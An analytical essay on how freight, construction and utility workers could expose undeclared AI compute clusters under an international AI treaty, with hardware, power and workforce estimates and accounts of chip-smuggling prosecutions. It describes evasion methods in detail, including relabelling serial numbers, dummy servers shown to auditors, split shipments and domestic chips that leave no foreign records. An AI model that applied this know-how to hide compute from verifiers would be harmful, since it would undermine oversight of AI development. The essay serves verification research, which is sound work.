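# What Freight, Construction and Utility Workers Can Reveal About Hidden AI Clusters

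## What a hidden cluster needs from people outside the lab

Most proposals for an international agreement to limit AI development work by controlling hardware. Developers train and run large AI models on accelerators, specialised chips such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs, and the biggest training runs need many thousands of them linked together. Inspectors can count and register chips, which is hard to do with software or ideas. A state trying to break such an agreement could hold back some of its chips and run them in an undeclared building. A large group of linked accelerators concealed this way is a hidden cluster, and the foreign government or international body that looks for it is the verifier.

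The AI researchers who use a hidden cluster may be few, hand-picked and closely watched, but workers from outside the lab also know the site exists. They deliver the servers, bolt them into racks, pull the power cables, weld the cooling pipes and pour the floor. Even if they never learn what the machines compute, they see what a verifier needs to know: how much equipment arrived, where it went and how much power it draws.

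### What states would have to declare

The fullest draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting work toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation). To allow inspectors to check compliance, it would require every set of chips above a small size to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Within 120 days, each state would have to submit a register of the location, type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. It would then have to update the register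 at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

The size limit is 16 H100-equivalents. The draft defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, an accelerator that went on sale in 2022. For chips that work mainly with shorter numbers, the draft uses a second measure called total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824.

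Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, by the draft's arithmetic, would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 operations. On the same assumptions (8-bit arithmetic, half of peak speed), a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take under three hours.

Under these terms, an undeclared cluster above the limit is a violation whatever it computes, so a witness does not need to know anything about AI. An electrician who reports a large computing hall at an address missing from the register has supplied the essential fact, even if the electrician believes the hall serves a bank. Scher and colleagues list interviews with technicians who know data-center construction as one way a state can find chips on its own territory.

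*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips from the factory rather than starting from the building, because only a handful of firms make the chips and secret data centers may be hard to detect. That argument is strong for chips not yet made but weaker for those a state bought or diverted before the tracking began. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) similarly argues that if tracking of new chips works, the search for hidden capacity is needed only when the agreement starts. Much of what outside workers could describe will therefore have happened before the agreement existed, when a new data center was an ordinary job and nobody had a reason to remember it.

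### How large a hidden cluster could be

The most explicit estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence to 2040. Both countries would locate all existing chips and move them into data centers that the other side may audit. A supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and both sides did their jobs well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, similarly states that investigators could trace about 98.5% of existing chips.

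Even a small share of the world's AI compute is a lot of hardware. The scenario puts the world total at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median for a covert project was about 1.5 million before any allowance for detection, and the scenario's storyline uses about 500,000. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts an open American national project at around 27 million.

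The interval describes what China could obtain without the United States getting *unambiguous* evidence of a violation. A driver's memory of forty crates, or a pipefitter's guess at the size of a cooling plant, is ambiguous evidence almost by definition. A diversion could therefore count as successful under this estimate despite a good deal of worker testimony, and the question is how much the United States could rely on that testimony.

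Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar order of magnitude from today's records. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, could identify the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can be traced too, which leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. The ceiling is loose because a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown building.

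Whether a hidden cluster of a given size would be dangerous depends on how much computing power everyone else has. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's release post, one reply held that 100,000 hidden GPUs would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, where declared computing keeps growing. They might bring a large advantage in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. A verifier may therefore care about different cluster sizes under different agreements.

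### The reference cluster

The later arithmetic uses an undeclared cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents as an example, called the reference cluster. It is about the size of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2025, which, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), held more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much power as a medium-sized city. The reference cluster is half the lower end of the Plan A interval, and the median covert project would equal fifteen reference clusters, in one place or several.

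A *server* is a single computer, which here holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors and network ports. A *rack* is a cabinet, roughly the size of a tall refrigerator, that holds servers. The *IT load* is the electric power that the servers and their network draw. A facility also needs power for cooling and to cover electrical losses. Its *overhead factor*, which the industry calls power usage effectiveness (PUE), is total facility power divided by IT load. A site with 100 MW of IT load and an overhead factor of 1.3 needs 130 MW. *Spare capacity* is equipment beyond that need. For example, a site that could run on three transformers may have four so that it keeps running when one fails. Adding up the ratings of all four would then overestimate the load by a third.

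How much hardware 100,000 H100-equivalents comes to depends heavily on the generation of chip.

Built with H100s, the cluster would have 100,000 chips in 12,500 eight-chip servers. Nvidia rates its own version of this server at up to 10.2 kW, so the servers together could draw 127.5 MW, or about 130 MW with a small allowance for the network. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 10 MW per 10,000 chips, which gives 100 MW. The gap is tolerable because servers seldom run at their rated maximum, but 130 MW is the safer figure for what an electrical designer would have to provide.

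The next generation, Blackwell, comes as a complete rack. NVIDIA's *Hardware* page lists 72 GPUs per rack, in 18 trays of four, along with switch trays, power shelves and liquid-cooling pipes. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a cloud vendor's comparison, puts one Blackwell chip at 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its score is therefore 5,000 × 8 = 40,000, or 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the reference cluster needs fewer chips, about 40,000 in 560 racks. Jackes (2026), in *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide*, gives 120 kW for a rack of the later Blackwell Ultra version, or 67 MW for all the racks. Network and storage add about 5 MW, for an IT load of 72 MW.

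The newest generation on sale is Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA says is shipping and ramping into full production. By CUDO Compute's figures, a Rubin chip performs 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 140,000, or nearly nine H100-equivalents. The reference cluster would need about 11,300 of these chips in 157 racks. The server maker Supermicro sells the racks in units of 16, with 1,152 GPUs and a power envelope of 5 MW per unit. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives a cooling capacity of 227 kW per rack. The cluster would take just under ten units, with about 36 MW for the racks alone and 49 MW for the full power envelopes.

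| Reference cluster (100,000 H100-equivalents) | H100 | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 | 40,000 | 11,300 |
| Servers or racks | 12,500 servers | 560 racks | 157 racks |
| IT load | 130 MW | 72 MW | 36–49 MW |
| Assumed overhead factor | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Facility power | 169 MW | 86 MW | 43–59 MW |

The overhead factors are assumptions. They are lower for the two liquid-cooled generations because liquid cooling needs less fan power. The conversions also rely on low-precision arithmetic, where newer chips have improved most. A verifier who counted only 16-bit speed would count each Rubin chip as fewer H100-equivalents, so the same capacity would take more racks.

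Suppose a worker knows for certain that a site has 100 MW of IT load but knows nothing about the chips. According to the table, the site could hold 77,000 H100-equivalents if it uses H100s, 139,000 if it uses Blackwell, and between 200,000 and 280,000 if it uses Vera Rubin. Not knowing the chip generation is enough to make the estimate uncertain by a factor of more than three. A second witness would remove much of that uncertainty even if they knew only whether the machines arrived as separate servers or as whole liquid-cooled racks.

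### The order of work and who does it

Two American projects indicate how long such a cluster takes to build. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the first phase of Colossus in Memphis, with 100,000 H100-generation accelerators, in 122 days, according to xAI and Nvidia. Training started 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI used a disused factory and brought in mobile gas turbines, so it didn't have to construct a building shell and avoided much of the wait for a grid connection. The site was publicly known, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses it as a case study.

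Abilene, Texas, is the more typical case. The developer Crusoe broke ground there in June 2024 on a campus for Oracle and OpenAI, later planned at about 1.2 GW. The first Blackwell racks arrived about a year after groundbreaking. At the site's busiest, several thousand people worked there each day.

Abilene gives a rough ratio of labour to power. If the site averaged 2,500 to 5,000 workers over two years, it used 5,000 to 10,000 worker-years for 1,200 MW, or four to eight worker-years per megawatt. At that rate, the H100 version of the reference cluster, at 169 MW, would need 700 to 1,400 worker-years. Developers rarely publish a split by trade, so the split below is based on judgement, and any row could be wrong by a factor of two.

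| Stage | Main trades | Duration | People on site at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Surveyors, earthmovers, drainage and road crews | 2–4 months | 50–150 |
| Power | Line and substation crews, high-voltage electricians, generator fitters | 9–15 months | 250–600 |
| Shell | Concrete crews, steel erectors, roofers | 4–8 months | 200–500 |
| Cooling | Pipefitters, welders, chiller and controls technicians | 4–8 months | 200–500 |
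| Delivery | Drivers, customs and warehouse staff, riggers | 1–3 months | 20–60 |
| Installation | Rack technicians, network and fibre cablers | 1–3 months | 100–300 |
| Commissioning | Test electricians, controls engineers, makers' field engineers | 2–4 months | 50–150 |

The stages overlap. Electricians start while the steel is still going up, and commissioning crews test one hall while others fill the next with racks. A new building of this size takes twelve to twenty-four months from first earthworks to full operation. The power supply usually determines how long, because large transformers and grid connections take longest to get. Colossus took four months, which is about the shortest anyone has managed, and that depended on already having a building.

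In Plan A, the state starts diverting chips one year before the deal. Given these durations, a state that began building at the same time would probably still have crews on site when inspections opened. To avoid that, it would have to start building earlier, reuse an existing building or accept a smaller cluster.

Because trades come and go, many more people also work on the site over time than are there at any moment. If the average worker stays four months, three people fill each worker-year, so 700 to 1,400 worker-years amount to roughly 2,000 to 4,000 people. Most of them will see only one stage. A roofer leaves before the first server arrives, and a rack technician may never see the substation. The crews at the top of the table can say the most about where the site is and how much power it was built for, while those at the bottom saw the chips.

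### Larger and smaller clusters

Straight scaling gives a first idea of how the number of potential witnesses moves with size.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Version | IT load | Worker-years | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | H100 | 13 MW | 70–135 | 200–400 |
| 10,000 | Blackwell | 7 MW | 35–70 | 100–200 |
| 100,000 | H100 | 130 MW | 700–1,400 | 2,000–4,000 |
| 100,000 | Blackwell | 72 MW | 350–700 | 1,000–2,000 |
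| 1 million | H100 | 1,300 MW | 7,000–14,000 | 20,000–40,000 |
| 1 million | Blackwell | 720 MW | 3,500–7,000 | 10,000–20,000 |

For small clusters, the actual number of workers could be even lower. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility for 10,000 H100-equivalents would take up roughly 2,000 square metres, the size of a modest warehouse. A state could take over an existing industrial building with a strong grid connection and do without the site and shell crews, leaving perhaps a hundred electricians, pipefitters and installers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, and satellite surveys also start to miss sites below about this size. But even a small cluster needs someone to design the electrical system, someone to arrange the grid connection, a haulier and a commissioning engineer, and these specialists tend to understand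 more of the whole project than a labourer does.

A million H100-equivalents on one site would be a construction project on the scale of Abilene or bigger. Ten sites of 100,000 would need about as much labour in total, but the state could choose how to staff them. If it used separate crews, it would have more people to keep quiet, though each would know about only one building. Sending the same trusted crew from site to site would sharply reduce the number of people involved, but every member would know about the whole programme. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, which spreads one training run over many locations, could let moderate amounts of computing, such as 5,000 chips, work together. Dividing the hardware that finely would make each building less conspicuous but require many more grid connections, deliveries and service visits.

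Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a state hiding a data center from satellites might build it underground or inside what looks like another kind of facility, and that either would probably take more accomplices than an ordinary data center. An underwater site would require one of the few firms that have experience building them.

Even so, a government could manage a few thousand people. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 at its peak, including construction workers, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* recounts that the FBI ran background checks on all of them. The reference cluster would need around 3% of that workforce or less, so a determined state could vet every one of its builders. The headcounts above are therefore estimates of how many people might know something, and far fewer would ever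 talk.

### Automation and the number of witnesses

Much writing on verification focuses first on the staff of the AI labs, because they know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the technical paper for OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. A hidden project that needed a team of that size would have hundreds of insiders, any of whom might use a whistleblower program or slip up in an interview.

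That number may fall, because AI systems already do a growing share of software engineering and AI research. Baker and colleagues expect that automation could weaken any form of checking that depends on people. They add that some human roles could persist even if AI engineers become fully automatable, including building and maintaining data centers. Their contributor counts probably leave out the workers in these roles, along with the employees of suppliers.

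If they are right, a project that once had 500 researchers and 3,000 builders might have 20 researchers and still nearly 3,000 builders. Most of the potential witnesses would then know where the cluster is and how big it is, but hardly any could say what it was training. Having so few witnesses to the training is manageable under an agreement like Scher and colleagues' draft, which forbids the undeclared cluster itself. It would be a much bigger problem under a treaty that let states keep undeclared clusters and restricted only what they ran on them.

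The argument is plausible for the next several years but shouldn't be relied on too heavily. Baker and colleagues offer it as a possibility and don't forecast how fast either group would shrink. Construction can also save labour without robots. Supermicro's 5 MW units come in standard designs, and the company's own team handles everything from site survey to deployment. Other makers deliver small data centers ready-built in containers. Such prefabrication moves work from the site to a factory, where the workers see the equipment but may not know its destination.

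Better chips also reduce the workforce. By the ratio used above, building the reference cluster with Vera Rubin racks instead of H100s would take roughly 500–1,400 people rather than 2,000–4,000, because there is less power capacity to install and less heat to remove. This reduction requires no advance in automation, and any state that can get the newest hardware can achieve it. A state limited to older or less efficient chips would need a bigger plant, and more people to build it, for the same computing capacity.

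A hidden cluster still needs some outsiders for maintenance after the builders leave, because chips fail, pumps wear out and generators need testing. A site like the reference cluster would keep perhaps a hundred technicians and guards on its rota, and makers' engineers would visit when something serious breaks. This group is small enough to vet carefully. It is also the only group whose knowledge stays current, since builders can only describe the site as it was when they left and cannot say whether anyone has since doubled the number of racks or removed them.

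## What freight, customs and warehouse workers can tell

Accelerators reach a hidden cluster as boxed freight. Few of the workers who move them ever see a chip, and only the driver who makes the final delivery has to see the building. But these workers can report how many boxes there were, what each one weighed and the next address on the paperwork.

### From the assembler to the last door

Suppose a foreign server maker sells complete racks to a buyer who plans to pass them on to a hidden site. The maker's export clerk prepares the invoice and packing list. A freight forwarder, which books transport for other companies, arranges the trucks and the flight or sailing. A customs broker files the entry at the border, warehouse workers store the goods and sometimes repack them, and a driver takes them to the next dock.

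| Person | What they see | What it supports | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export clerk | Model, serial numbers, price, buyer, declared end user | Chip type and exact count | Anything after the first delivery |
| Freight forwarder | Pallets, weight, dimensions, addresses, who pays | Size of the consignment and its next stops | The contents, if the order omits them |
| Customs broker | Declared goods, value, origin, consignee | Importer's name, value per kilogram | The true contents, unless someone opens a crate |
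| Warehouse hand | Crates, labels, shock sensors, repacking | Count, maker, signs of disguise | Earlier and later stops |
| Driver | Load, weight, gate, receiving dock | One exact address | Whether that address is the last |

Workers can infer some of a shipment's contents from its packaging. A Blackwell rack is more than two metres tall and travels upright in its own crate, usually on a trailer with air suspension. Shippers attach shock and tilt sensors that change colour if someone drops or tips the crate. Hospital scanners and telephone equipment travel in much the same way, so one such crate is weak evidence, but several hundred identical crates for a single consignee are hard to explain as anything except equipment for a large computing hall.

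A New Jersey case suggests how much a freight worker can learn even when the shipper hides what the goods are. In *Criminal Complaint*, O'Neill (2025), a Commerce Department agent, sets out US prosecutors' allegations that Fanyue Gong conspired to smuggle Nvidia hardware to China. Much of the account comes from a representative of the logistics company that stored the goods. The customer's orders gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but left out the usual description of the contents. However, the representative had watched a crew open one shipment, seen the Nvidia markings and photographed the boards. The representative also knew that 14 pallets were in the warehouse and 26 more were coming, that a crew would arrive on May 12, 2025, and that every shipment for this customer went on to the same warehouse in New York.

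People further along the supply chain knew less, and nobody in O'Neill's account named a data center. Employees of the New York shipping firm told agents that they had sent several consignments of "adapters" to Canada for someone in Hong Kong. The firm's export filings gave the final destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport, which goods pass through on their way elsewhere. A man who relabelled boards on four or five occasions knew they were Nvidia products and suspected the work "was not a good thing", but he didn't know where the packages went after he left.

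### A few dozen truckloads

The reference cluster is light for something that costs billions of dollars. Its Blackwell version has 560 racks of about 1.4 tonnes each, or 784 tonnes in total. Crates might bring that to 920 tonnes. A large truck carries about 20 tonnes, or twelve crated racks, so 47 loads would move all the racks. A Boeing 747 freighter lifts about 130 tonnes and could move them in eight flights.

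The H100 version has 12,500 servers weighing about 130 kg each, which comes to 1,625 tonnes unpacked and about 2,100 tonnes packed. By weight alone, that is a little over 100 truckloads, but boxed servers tend to fill a trailer before they reach its weight limit. If each server has its own pallet and the pallets are stacked two high, a trailer with 26 pallet positions holds 52 servers, and the shipment needs 240 truckloads.

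A shipper can make the shipment much smaller by sending only the boards that carry the chips. One message in Gong's group chat recorded 30 units on three pallets, which O'Neill takes to be boards with room for eight accelerators each. At ten boards to a pallet, 12,500 boards need 1,250 pallets, or 48 trucks. The empty server cases can follow separately as ordinary computer parts.

| Form of the reference cluster | Units | Weight before packing | Truckloads | Weight per H100-equivalent |
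|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 12,500 | 1,625 tonnes | 110–240 | 16 kg |
| Blackwell racks | 560 | 784 tonnes | 47 | 8 kg |
| Vera Rubin racks (assuming 1.8 tonnes each) | 157 | 280 tonnes | 18 | 3 kg |

These figures leave out network cabinets, storage and spare parts, which might add 10–20%. Tonnage is a poor measure of computing power until someone identifies the chips. By these figures, a haulier who moved 800 tonnes of servers might have moved the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s if the servers used H100s, 100,000 if they were Blackwell racks, or nearly 290,000 if they were Vera Rubin racks.

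Fewer than 30 people could handle all 47 loads, while 1,000 to 2,000 would work on the site at some stage. Ten drivers could make the deliveries in about five trips each. A crew of six riggers, unloading 30 racks a day, would finish in 19 working days. Another six people could run one warehouse along the route, and about six more could do the paperwork. A state can find 30 reliable people far more easily than 2,000, so a verifier has less reason to expect a leak from freight than from construction. But each freight worker would see a lot of the shipment, since even a driver who made only five of the 47 trips would carry about a tenth of the cluster.

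Value per kilogram is another clue, mainly for customs brokers and insurers. At the prices in the smuggling cases described below, accelerator hardware is worth roughly $2,200 a kilogram, both for H100 servers and for newer equipment. Ordinary industrial machinery is worth tens of dollars a kilogram. A shipper who calls the goods "adapters" on a customs form therefore has to give a false value too, or risk someone noticing that the value is too high for the weight. An insurer would need something closer to the true value, though a state can go without insurance and bear any loss itself.

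### Where the count goes wrong

A state could send the 560 racks through four forwarders over six months. Each would handle 140 racks, or about 25,000 H100-equivalents, and might take them for a mid-sized commercial order. A verifier who heard from only one forwarder would estimate the cluster at a quarter of its real size. A verifier who heard from more people could double-count, because a port worker and a warehouse hand may both describe the same racks. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, had a similar problem and could not settle how many of the chips reporters saw on sale in China were among those prosecutors said had left a server maker.

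Pallet counts also give only a rough estimate of the number of accelerators. The New Jersey representative expected 40 pallets in all. At ten boards each, a verifier would infer 400 boards and 3,200 accelerators. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a companion filing, reproduces the smugglers' own inventory, which listed 91 H200 boards, or 728 accelerators if each was full. The rest of the inventory was 43 older A100 modules, 29 motherboards, 14 cards and two whole servers. If all 40 pallets had arrived, the estimate would have been more than four times the H200 total. An estimate from only the 14 pallets already in the warehouse would still have been about 50% too high.

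Serial numbers could correct much of this. Suppose one witness notes the serial numbers of 60 racks at a port, another notes 56 at a warehouse, and six appear on both lists. If the second list is a fair sample, then about 6/56 of all the racks are on the first list, and the total is about 60 × 56 / 6 = 560. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. But if a crew relabels the racks between the port and the warehouse, so that only one of the six matches survives, the estimate rises to 3,360.

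Relabelling is quick. In April 2025 Gong's crew reported relabelling 60 units in a day. If those were eight-chip boards, as O'Neill believes, the crew disguised up to 480 accelerators. At that speed, ten crews could relabel every board in the H100 version of the reference cluster in about a month.

False labels don't always remove the evidence. One of the false stickers described the product as an adapter module but carried a part number starting with 900-21010, as Nvidia's part numbers for H100 cards do. A photograph of that sticker would be more useful than a warehouse worker's memory of the word "adapter". The disguise is also informative, since few honest shippers pay people to cover a manufacturer's name. It may point only to tax fraud or ordinary smuggling, but a verifier can use it to choose which boxes to follow.

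Even a perfect count may not reveal the final address, because each worker is normally told only the next dock. If a shipper puts one warehouse between the port and the hidden site and uses a different haulier for the last leg, nobody who handled the cargo before the warehouse learns where it ended up. Customs paperwork doesn't solve this, because it records the consignee the importer chose, which may be a rented office.

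### How much hardware smugglers have moved

Chip smuggling into China in violation of US export controls is the nearest thing to a real test of freight workers as witnesses. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (90% interval), with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and more than six times the reference cluster. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

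The researchers made the estimate in two ways. They first added up known allegations of diversion, in which chips left legitimate supply chains, and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undiscovered cases. This gave a median of 530,000.

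The other estimate multiplies the number of resellers inside China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, the researchers assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. They added a share for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median result was 700,000 chips. The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the one based on diversion because indictments contain specific quantities.

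The estimated total depends mostly on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI uses a central value of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, though a note gives the upper end as 60%. It based this estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, a detection rate of 25% would imply a total of 600,000, while 10% would imply 1.5 million and 80% fewer than 190,000.

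Two earlier estimates are broadly compatible. The Center for a New American Security estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent estimates, because ChinaTalk built on the Center's figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the same work.

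Where the numbers came from matters as much to a verifier as the total. Two companies account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversion: the customer in the Supermicro case, described below, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 when it inspected the company's sites. The suspicion that 50,000 were missing came from comparing these two figures and required no information from warehouse workers. The comparison could not show where the missing chips were, or whether they had gone to China.

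Some chip resellers did talk to reporters. Wall Street Journal reporters contacted 25 of the more than 70 distributors they found, and a New York Times reporter spoke to 11 vendors. Vendors had reason to talk, because selling these chips is legal inside China and they wanted customers. A state hiding a cluster from inspectors would have no such open market, so a verifier could probably collect less evidence than these reporters did.

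### How the cases came to light

The prosecutions give some evidence of whether handlers report suspicious shipments on their own initiative. In the New Jersey case, several handlers gave useful accounts, but an investigation was already under way. The logistics company's representative told agents about the pallets in an interview on May 10, 2025. O'Neill does not say whether the representative or the agents made first contact. Two days later, an undercover agent watched two men cover Nvidia labels with labels for "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. The government then took away more than $30 million of hardware.

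The relabeller who described the work to agents had already been arrested on an immigration charge. Fox's filing about Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT services company in Virginia, relies partly on one of the company's employees. Agents approached the employee, who cooperated without payment, but rewards for tips might bring others forward sooner.

The accounts of Gong's and Yuan's conduct are allegations, but another part of the same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, has produced convictions. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling H100 and H200 accelerators worth at least $160 million.

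The largest case concerns Supermicro servers. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Justice's March 2026 announcement, alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for buyers in China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks in spring 2025. A logistics company allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes before the last international leg. Its packers would have known who made the servers, roughly how many there were and that they were being disguised.

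None of those packers appears in the announcement as an informant. The first sign of trouble in the public record came from office staff. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says that Supermicro's compliance team held up shipments and began audits as the front company's orders grew. The defendants allegedly responded with false leases to make it look as if the buyer had enough data-center space for its purchases. An export clerk or account manager could ask any customer whether it has the space and power for its order, such as a purchase of 500 racks.

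The defendants also allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real product, for auditors to count. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, and prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at dummies. That many real servers, with eight Blackwell chips each, would have equaled 42,000 H100-equivalents, or two-fifths of the reference cluster. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras filmed two men allegedly using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummies.

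Under an AI agreement, a state could use the same trick at a declared site while the real machines ran elsewhere. It might also install servers for an inspection, then dismantle them and ship them on. A warehouse worker who honestly reported two thousand boxed servers would then support the false declaration. Workers who had handled both the real servers and the hollow copies could expose it, since a loaded eight-chip server weighs about 130 kg and a hollow copy presumably weighs less. An inspector could check without a witness by picking a few boxes at random and turning the machines on.

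Ting-Wei Sun, a defendant whom prosecutors call a fixer, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former manager in Taiwan, has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant.

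A related prosecution in Taiwan concerns how the servers were sold. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that an order of eight or more normally triggered an on-site inspection. A trading firm allegedly ordered 130 through a distributor, which kept Supermicro from examining the buyer directly. Prosecutors say that 74 of the 130 entered China, according to EconoTimes. A freight worker who saw all 130 leave the assembler could have counted them correctly, but using that count as the number diverted to China would overstate the diversion by about three-quarters.

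Prosecutors' disclosures about EarthMade Computer, a California reseller, also mention no freight handler. They charged its owner, Greg Lui, in autumn 2026 with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, and he has not been convicted. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), a federal prosecutor says that Lui used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, which Lui allegedly sent from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. That admission identified the country and the type of buyer, but not the building.

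The 27 servers would have weighed under four tonnes and fitted on part of one truck. At the same price per server, $300 million buys about 1,070 servers, or some 20 truckloads over two years, so none of the drivers would have thought the work unusual. The payments were odder, because two Malaysian shipping companies sent EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. An accounts clerk might well wonder why freight firms were paying for servers.

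Trade records can expose some shipments without a witness. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, slightly less than one of Lui's servers. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and says the true volume is almost certainly larger. This kind of search would miss chips declared as "adapters", so a verifier would need someone who saw inside the box to identify them.

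In these cases, investigators learned a lot from handlers once they knew whom to ask, but the public papers contain no clear example of a handler starting a case. Handlers may have started some, since prosecutors often protect informants and reveal no more than they need to for a charge. Still, the lack of examples fits how little most of these workers knew. Missing labels and odd routes are common in freight, so a worker would have to recognise the goods and know the export rules to see a crime.

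Tighter export rules may put more people in a position to notice hidden AI clusters. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Each licence application involves more staff who must ask who will use the chips and where.

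### Chips that never cross a border

Most of the witnesses in these cases were involved because the hardware had to cross a national border. A state that makes its own accelerators, or takes them from stock already inside its borders, does not need export clerks abroad, foreign forwarders or customs brokers, so their records would not exist either. That leaves a chip factory, a server assembler, and perhaps a warehouse and a domestic haulier, all under one government's control. A foreign verifier could not subpoena any of them.

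China is the obvious example. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C accelerators across 16 racks and provides about 300 H100-equivalents on 16-bit arithmetic. The reference cluster would need about 330 of these systems, or about 5,300 racks. At a tonne per rack, that is roughly 265 truckloads, compared with 47 for Blackwell, though newer Huawei systems would need fewer. Using domestic hardware therefore removes the witnesses a verifier could most easily reach, and gives more work to drivers and riggers the verifier would struggle to contact.

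It also changes which records are useful. For imported chips, the foreign seller's ledger gives a total that the buying state cannot alter. For domestic chips, a verifier would have to estimate the factory's output from wafers, memory purchases or staff at the plant. The verifier then has no reliable total to compare with a truck driver's count, and cannot tell whether 5,000 racks on a road are missing from the register or already on it.

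### The *BBC China*

The best-known success of shipping evidence against a secret weapons programme began with someone outside the shipping industry. In October 2003 the German-owned freighter *BBC China* was carrying parts for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to Libya. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts for the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist, which shipped them through Dubai. American and British intelligence tracked the cargo, and the ship's owner diverted the ship to Taranto, Italy, at the two governments' request. Inspectors there removed five containers. Libya, which was already in talks with both governments, publicly gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December.

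To a dock worker, these were just more containers of machine parts. The CIA had been penetrating Khan's network for years. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had worked at the Malaysian factory, later said on Swiss television that he had alerted the agency to the shipment. An engineer in that position knew what the parts were for, which no forwarder's document would have revealed. Shipping information then identified the vessel, its route and when it would be within reach of a friendly port, none of which an engineer in a factory could control or follow.

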